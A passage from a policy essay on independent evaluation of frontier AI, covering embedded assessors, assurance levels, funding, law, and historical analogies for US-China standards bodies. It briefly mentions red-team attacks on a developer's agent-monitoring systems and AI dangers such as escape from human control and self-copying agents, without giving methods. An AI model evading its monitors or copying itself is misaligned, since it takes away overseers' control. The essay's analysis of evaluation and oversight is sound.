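Transluce itself says that this isn't comparable to "employee-level" access. Its staff will at least report what they asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the board committee will get the unredacted findings.

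Apollo has a larger pilot, with six people for four months, but it too has restrictions. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. They also have no access to the internal messaging system, a gap that the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx criticised in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

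Goodfire's role is closer to consulting, since its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It also has a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in it in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but AEF-1 would not clearly forbid such control. The standard bars control by the developer under test and requires only disclosure of a competitor's stake.

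OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it hopes to help establish best practices. Its claim about standards is fair in the sense that AEF-1 was written for outside evaluations in general, not specifically for embedded ones. The industry's earlier position left even more to each company's discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of the leading developers, said its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their own results, test their methods or add expertise they lack. A standard on those terms would describe how to arrange an outside test but would not require one.

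### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that access produces useful results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why that is difficult. The evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

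The explanation is plausible because METR was studying how AI speeds up AI development. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers outside the two organisations can't check METR's interpretation against that evidence, as they can check CODATA's calculation against its published data, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. Accountants check a company's books against established rules, but no one has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so evaluators have no comparable rules for checking a company's claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore wants the evidence published, because researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on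 judgements they can't examine. Publishing seems right for methods and test results, but it is harder to justify for training secrets, which may be the evidence that matters most for a question like METR's.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. These describe how much confidence a reader can place in an assessment's conclusion, whereas the access levels describe what an evaluator can see of a model.

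- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 needs more private information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the whole company, including models that only its employees use.
- AAL-3 takes still less on trust and covers more of the company's systems and procedures.
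- At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it in any way that matters.

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, for technical and organisational reasons. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change, since a new model version can make a report misleading within days.

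The scheme could be useful even to someone who doubts that audits work, because it would stop a company from presenting a week of black-box testing as a full inspection. But someone has to assign the level, and an auditor has an interest in giving its own audits a high one. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. They model it on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or audits, so they would benefit if audits became routine.

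### Who pays

If developers pay evaluators directly, funding grows with the industry and no donor is needed. But an evaluator who depends on repeat business may go easy on the client. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for checking its accounts and $27 million for other services, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. The forum's letter rules out both payment that depends on the findings and other significant business with the developer, but it doesn't rule out ordinary fees. Brundage and colleagues add waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

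If developers paid evaluators through a pooled fund, no single company could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee. A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would have the leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The companies could still withhold money together, and one that refused to contribute would still benefit from the public trust in AI that its competitors had paid for. American accounting oversight avoids both problems because the law makes listed companies pay for it.

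Philanthropy now pays for much of the work. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly five times the value of the British government's four-year contract with NPL's Centre for AI Measurement. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, but the companies give it large amounts of free computing. Donors can have conflicts too. Some hold stakes in AI companies, and AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose those stakes, according to Bak-Coleman. Others belong to the effective altruism movement, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics have attacked several evaluators for their ties to it. Foundations can also change their priorities, whereas a measurement laboratory has to keep its references for decades.

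Public funding has the longest record and supported the national laboratories. It already pays for AISI and NIST, and a little reaches METR through AISI and the European AI Office. But governments also buy AI and want domestic companies to succeed, so a ministry might not welcome a finding that its country's best model is unsafe.

A levy set by law, with an independent body choosing the evaluators, looks like the best way to pay for routine testing. It would not make evaluators fully independent, however, because they need more than money from developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR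 stands by its conclusions, and each of these choices may have been reasonable, but it felt this pressure even though it had taken no money from the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR cannot be such a check, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives. A legal right of access would make an evaluator less dependent on a company's goodwill.

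### Are publicity and competition enough?

Companies might accept shared standards without a law, because they already compete to look safe. Events in autumn 2026 offer some support for this. Altman's pledge followed Amodei's, and OpenAI admitted four assessors although no law required it. Voluntary cooperation has also uncovered new vulnerabilities at both companies. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents, and in October, METR and Redwood Research described a similar exercise at OpenAI.

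But publicity only works if the public knows what happened. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the public heard about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is slightly too strong, since Hugging Face's security staff had noticed suspicious activity, but few victims are as well equipped to notice. Holz argues more broadly in *Who checks what AI can do?* that outsiders could not reproduce or verify what had happened inside the laboratories, which is hard to dispute.

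Competition also requires results that customers can compare. In its risk report, METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also let participants drop out without announcement. These concessions probably helped persuade several rivals to take part, but customers would have learned little from the report about which developer was safest.

Finally, a company gets most of the good publicity when it makes a promise, and few people read the contract two months later. OpenAI's pilots are worthwhile, but they offer less than Altman promised. Publicity seems to be effective at getting companies to admit evaluators, but much less effective at influencing what those evaluators get to see.

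### How a voluntary standard gains force

A contract is the simplest way to hold developers to a standard, and developers already use contracts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the parties agree on access, security, independence and legal protection before an assessment begins, so that a developer can't cut off access when the findings become uncomfortable. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators insisted on the same terms, a voluntary standard could become normal practice without government involvement, though a developer could still hire a less demanding evaluator.

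Legislators can also refer to standards in law, as the United States did when it adopted the workplace limits of 1968. California's SB 53 is much less strict. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they take account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. They must also disclose how far they used third-party evaluators. The law doesn't name a standard or require an outside test, but a developer that ignored a widely accepted standard would have to explain itself in public.

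Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in 2026, requires developers to give auditors access, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This comes closest to giving evaluators what they lack, a right of access that doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. Its value will depend on who qualifies as an auditor and what the audit has to cover, and a scientific body could write the standards for both.

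Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised standard", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to show that it is adequate. No harmonised standard is available yet for the most capable general-purpose models, so their developers can rely on the code of practice instead. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the legal duties behind it are binding, and companies that breach them can be fined. The code calls for independent outside evaluations, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because of the second exception, the shortage of evaluators could let some developers legally skip outside evaluation.

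The White House has not published its framework for testing AI models before release. Officials previewed it only to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to The Next Web. In a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, more than 25 organisations asked for the framework to be published. They argue that secrecy helps the largest developers, who know what the tests will require.

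Procurement could have a quick effect, because governments are large customers and can put conditions in a contract without passing a new law. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits of the AI that governments buy, especially for health and defence. Using procurement this way is still mostly a proposal. So is using insurance, although some companies already sell cover for AI. Insurers have long used Underwriters Laboratories' ratings to set terms for insuring the contents of safes, and they could ask AI developers for test results in the same way. But they need to estimate how often losses occur, and they can't do that from today's incident records. Many insurers have instead sought permission to exclude AI from their general policies.

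Regulation may create the demand for common standards that exporters created in the 1990s. A developer that sells everywhere could soon face an audit in Illinois, an outside evaluation under the European code and a federal test before release, each with its own evaluators and paperwork. If the same tests could satisfy all three, a common standard would save the developer time and money, giving it a reason to support one even if it had never wanted outside evaluation.

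## Would rival states accept standards from one scientific body?

Rival states have long used the same units and chemical names, even when their governments barely spoke to each other. The bodies that set such standards have a more mixed record. One group of scientific unions initially excluded the countries that had lost a war. The world's weather services ran a network without a treaty for about seventy-five years, then asked governments to take it over.

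The most important rivals in AI are the United States and China. Their scientists still sit on some of the same measurement committees, but China is not in the Network. In March 2026, China's main scientific associations turned against a leading AI conference because of a dispute over sanctions.

### Unions for the winning side

IUPAC later handled American and Soviet claims to the same elements, but when it started in 1919, it was only for the Allies and countries friendly to them. Delegations from twelve allied nations had met in London, Paris and Brussels and set up an International Research Council, which was to control scientific relations through a union for each discipline. According to Fox's *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*, the Council's guiding principle was to exclude Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire. Scientists from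 those countries could not attend the congresses, and nobody was supposed to speak German there.

The Allied academies objected that German scientists had signed a manifesto in 1914 denying German war guilt and war crimes. According to *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013), the academies also wanted to stop Germany from regaining its pre-war dominance in international science.

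Some scientists soon objected to the policy. Dutch chemists joined IUPAC but disliked the exclusion of colleagues they had worked with for years, and by 1923 a leading American chemist was arguing for the Germans' return. Physicists informally agreed to keep their union more or less dormant until German physicists could join, according to Mapping Ignorance's *International scientific institutions between war and peace*. The Council changed its rules only in 1926, after the Locarno agreements had begun to reconcile France and Germany. Many scientists had wanted the change earlier, so its timing seems to have depended on diplomacy.

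Germany then declined to join the Council, and some German scientists organised a counter-boycott. German scientists nevertheless attended the unions' congresses regularly in the later 1920s. In 1930 a large German delegation got a standing ovation at IUPAC's assembly in Liège, which also elected Fritz Haber, the pioneer of gas warfare, as a vice-president. A year later a looser federation, the forerunner of today's International Science Council, replaced the Council. Fully reversing the exclusion, which the Allies had arranged in a few months, took more than a decade.

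### Why the weather services wanted a treaty

Meteorologists had a stronger practical reason to cooperate, because weather crosses borders and a small European country could not forecast its weather from its own observations alone. In 1873 the national weather services of Europe and the United States founded the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) to agree on instruments, units and the exchange of data. Its members were the directors of government services, but they met as scientists, and no government had to follow their decisions.

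*Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006) shows how slowly the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) gathered shared climate data. From 1905 the IMO tried to collect monthly and annual averages of pressure, temperature and rainfall from about 500 land stations, two for each area roughly twice the size of France. Observers used different methods, and most of the data came by post. The figures for 1911 appeared in 1917, later volumes were up to thirteen years late, and the series stopped with the data for 1932. The IMO had no permanent secretariat until 1926 and never had more than $20,000 a year to spend.

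The directors disagreed about the remedy. Some feared that official status would turn them into spokesmen for their governments and let politicians into the meetings. Others thought that only governments could make the services use the same standards. Edwards gives four reasons why the second group won:

- A treaty on air navigation had created an intergovernmental commission in 1919 with its own weather standards, and governments officially recognised that commission instead of the IMO's.
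- A new theory of weather fronts made observations from most of the northern hemisphere directly useful to forecasters.
- Teletype and shortwave radio let services exchange those observations within hours.
- The observations arrived in so many different codes that a 1945 handbook declined to survey them all.

The scientific case for common standards was getting stronger while the International Meteorological Organization (IMO), which wrote them, was losing its authority. In 1929 the IMO asked governments for official status, and they mostly ignored the letter. After 1935 it sent its invitations to governments and asked them to name their weather directors as official delegates, which Edwards calls an attempt to get endorsement "by stealth". In 1939 its president complained that its resolutions did not bind countries enough and that it lacked adequate money. The war delayed the move to official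 status, but 31 governments signed a convention in 1947 to create the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which took over in 1951. The WMO now describes nongovernmental status as "incompatible" with the importance that meteorology had acquired by the mid-1930s.

The treaty brought in more money, and the WMO's annual budget grew from about $300,000 in the early 1950s to nearly $4 million by 1968. By 1972 the WMO and the UN's development programme had paid for some 700 expert missions and 1,500 fellowships in poorer countries. The United States gave most of the WMO's share of this aid. The Soviet Union typically gave about half as much, nearly all of it in kind, so both Cold War rivals were building up the same network.

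Members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) followed its decisions much less than the directors had hoped. They promised to "do their utmost" to carry out decisions, but any member could refuse one by writing to the secretary-general with its reasons. The Soviet Union and some other members kept taking observations every two hours, though most members thought every three hours was enough. In 1955 the WMO divided its rules into those necessary for a minimal global data set and those that were only desirable, but for years members still often departed from the necessary ones.

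Joining the UN system also brought the WMO the politics that the sceptics had feared. The rule that only sovereign states could be full members kept out the People's Republic of China and Germany, which was then divided. The WMO invited the Chinese to attend as observers, but few countries wanted observer status, and only five non-members sent anyone to the 1955 congress.

An AI standards body could lose its authority, as the IMO did, if regulators wrote their own test rules first and developers had to follow them. It would also lack the IMO's great advantage, which was that a weather service withholding its observations could expect to lose its neighbours' and forecast worse the next day. A country that keeps its AI test results secret loses very little, and it may gain if a rival could have used them to learn what the country's models can do.

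### What happened at NeurIPS

On 23 March 2026 the foundation behind NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, published a handbook tying submissions to American sanctions law (Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026) gives the date). The handbook linked to a government search tool that covers far more organisations than NeurIPS is obliged to turn away. Various American agencies restrict Huawei, DJI, the chipmaker SMIC and universities such as Beihang, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Researchers at these organisations had good reason to think they could no longer submit papers.

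Two days later the China Computer Federation urged Chinese computer scientists not to review for or submit papers to NeurIPS. It also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Huanqiu's *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body of scientists and engineers, stopped taking applications for funding to attend. According to CAST's *Statement* (2026), the year's NeurIPS papers would not count as representative achievements in applications for CAST's own projects, but CAST would still credit them if a Chinese society had evaluated them. Press reports described a broader policy, saying that CAST would no longer recognise the papers.

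NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and replaced the link. It said that the rule covered only the US Treasury's list of blocked persons and organisations, and that its policy was the same as in earlier years and consistent with that of other international conferences.

The error was clerical, if NeurIPS is right, but the sanctions are real and would affect a standards body more than a conference. As Caixin Global notes, the Treasury's sanctions office said in 2004 that ordinary peer review and copy-editing for sanctioned parties were allowed, but that co-writing with them or substantially rewriting their work might not be. People who draft a standard together are co-writing. Even if the committee were based in Switzerland, where IUPAC is registered, its American members would still have to obey American law.

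On 14 April, 16 Chinese scientific associations, including the Computer Federation, published an initiative on AI governance. They want AI to stay under human control and list loss of control, self-replication and "autonomous escape" among its dangers (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*). Western evaluators would recognise these dangers. The associations also oppose "academic barriers", probably referring to NeurIPS.

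The associations say they are suited to setting standards because they are professional, neutral and able to work across borders (Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*). People make much the same case for IUPAC. But the associations also support a UN governing body for AI, which would be intergovernmental, and CAST's release restated China's official policy. An American scientist might well ask whether the associations could publish a finding that Beijing disliked, and a Chinese scientist could ask the same about NIST and Washington.

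### China's measurement plan

Chinese regulators have begun to build their own system for measuring AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Development and Reform Commission announced a guideline on 28 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026).

The regulators' aims are similar to what a BIPM workshop might propose. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026) reports that they want the performance of AI to be "measurable, comparable and traceable", and that they plan reference datasets, test datasets and national research centres. They also want methods for monitoring the internal states of AI systems, because it is hard to explain how the systems reach their decisions. Most of the applications are commercial or medical. The plan covers 14 sectors, including manufacturing, transport and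 healthcare, and the first pilot projects will be in areas such as healthcare and government supervision. Tang doesn't mention tests of whether AI systems can help with weapons or cyberattacks.

The regulators also want measuring devices based on "independent intellectual property rights", so they evidently don't plan to rely on foreign ones. This need not divide the field, because national laboratories have always kept their own standards and the metrology system works by comparing them. If China and the United States each build a reference dataset for, say, medical diagnosis, a few laboratories could run the same models on both and publish how far the results differ. The comparison would run into trouble if neither country gave the other's laboratories access to its dataset.

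China is more involved in ISO and IEC. At a briefing on 24 November, an official of the market regulator said China was leading work there on 29 basic AI standards and coordinating another 49 for particular industries (付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). The 29 cover subjects such as data governance, human-machine interaction and trustworthiness. Both figures are the regulator's own and count standards still under development, which other countries may amend or reject, since each national delegation has one vote.

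China led the drafting of ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality for AI, and a Chinese standards official said at the briefing that EU bodies now use it as a technical reference when they assess compliance. If so, China's leading role didn't stop them from using a standard they found useful. Data quality is an easy case, though, because a standard on it reveals nothing about what either side's models can do.

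### Where both sides still meet

The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which directs the international metrology system, has members from both the United States and China. CIPM's *Session I of the 115th meeting* (2026) lists James Olthoff of the United States as a vice-president and J. Qu as the Chinese member. Both attended the March session, where Qu was scheduled to speak about a task group on quantum technology. The 18 members come from 18 countries, none of them Russia. The committee's officers had discussed "the current geopolitical situation" the day before the session, which suggests they think it could affect the committee.

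The Metre Convention's rules make it easier for rivals to stay because they mostly concern whether members have paid their dues, which gives members less to quarrel about. In March the Bureau's director reported that Iran might be suspended at the start of 2027 for unpaid dues, which Iran was trying to pay. The early Research Council, by contrast, excluded countries for the side they had fought on, and the WMO excluded countries because their statehood was disputed.

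NIST and NIM, China's national metrology institute, both belong to the Bureau's small task group on trustworthy AI, which Britain's NPL chairs, according to BIPM's *FORUM-MD ad hoc Task Group on Secure and Trustworthy AI*. The group has produced no standard yet, and its planned work is far from testing models for dangerous abilities. That may be why both laboratories can belong to it. Informal contacts have gone further. Western and Chinese scientists met in Beijing in March 2024 to discuss "red lines" for AI, and the first international scientific report on AI safety drew on experts from 30 countries, including China. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) concludes that such exchanges can make the subject less political, but warns that scientists have political biases too and that governments can use their findings selectively.

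Chatham House also notes that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty and social stability than Western governments do, a disagreement that better measurement would not remove. A chatbot that criticises the Communist Party might therefore fail a Chinese safety test and pass an American one. A joint committee could avoid this dispute by listing hazards separately and letting each country choose among them. It would probably do best to start with hazards that both sides fear, such as an agent that copies itself to other machines.

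### Tests that cannot be published

People in rival countries trust CODATA's values largely because anyone can repeat the calculation from published experiments. But some AI safety tests would be difficult to share even with close allies. Publishing a test on biological weapons, for example, would reveal detailed questions and answers about how to make them.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, deals with this in more detail than most guidance. It asks evaluators to report much the same details as the Network's guidance does, along with any conflict of interest, but to hold back three kinds of material:

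- datasets with dangerous content, such as questions about chemical weapons or cyberattacks
- working methods for getting past a model's safeguards
- test questions that developers could use for training

For the dangerous datasets, evaluators can still publish how they built and checked the questions, along with harmless invented examples. According to ISED, much of the third kind may have to stay private, because a developer can use a few released questions to generate many similar ones.

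Outsiders can still check whether an evaluation meets part of a standard when its questions are secret. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. Anyone can check that interval without seeing the questions. But outsiders can't check whether the questions were good, or whether a model that answered them could actually help someone make a weapon.

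ISED's answer is to share the least with the public, more with trusted bodies, and the full findings with the developer. It names the members of the Network as suitable recipients of jailbreak methods. This arrangement makes sense for countries in the Network, but China is not a member. Chinese evaluators would be asked to accept results from tests they can't see, run by institutes that share the details only among themselves. American evaluators would presumably be just as reluctant to accept results from a secret Chinese test.

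Rivals could still learn something about each other's tests. A laboratory could publish a checksum of its secret questions in advance, which would let it prove later that it had not changed them. Two laboratories could also run their own secret chemistry tests on the same five downloadable models and publish only the order in which the models finished. If the tests had nothing in common, the chance of getting the same order would be:

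1 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 1/120

Matching results would suggest that the tests measure something in common, but that might only be general ability, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. To check, the laboratories would have to pick models whose strength in chemistry differs from their strength elsewhere. Even then, matching results would not show how dangerous a model with a given score is.

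### With China or without it

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups. The first is the countries that signed a declaration at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group close to today's Network. The second is the United States and China, with or without the other signatories. The third is as broad as the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

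| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| United States and China | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

The ratings are the paper's own judgements. The low score for speed is plausible, since ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years. The low score for expertise is less plausible for a group that would include China, the United States and every other country with a strong AI industry, unless the experts did not take part.

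The paper also groups measurement with product testing and assigns both to the like-minded countries. That seems right for thresholds, which depend on how much risk a society will tolerate, but wrong for measurement, which rivals have shared most successfully. American and Chinese laboratories have accepted each other's listed calibrations since 1999, despite their countries' wider disagreements.

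There are good reasons to leave China out of some of the work. A smaller group can move faster, and its members are more willing to show each other dangerous material. It also doesn't always need China's help, as the British and American institutes showed when they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. But if Chinese developers and laboratories use different methods, their published scores won't be comparable with anyone else's, and the history of the Research Council suggests that a country excluded at the start may decline a later invitation.

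The two approaches can run side by side. The Network could keep the dangerous tests, while BIPM's task group or the ISO/IEC committee handled vocabulary, reporting and comparisons that use harmless questions. NIST, NPL and NIM could start by running the same few hundred questions on one downloadable model and sending sealed results to a fourth laboratory. They would learn whether they can get the same score when neither the model nor the questions are secret. American and Chinese institutes do not appear to have tried this together yet.
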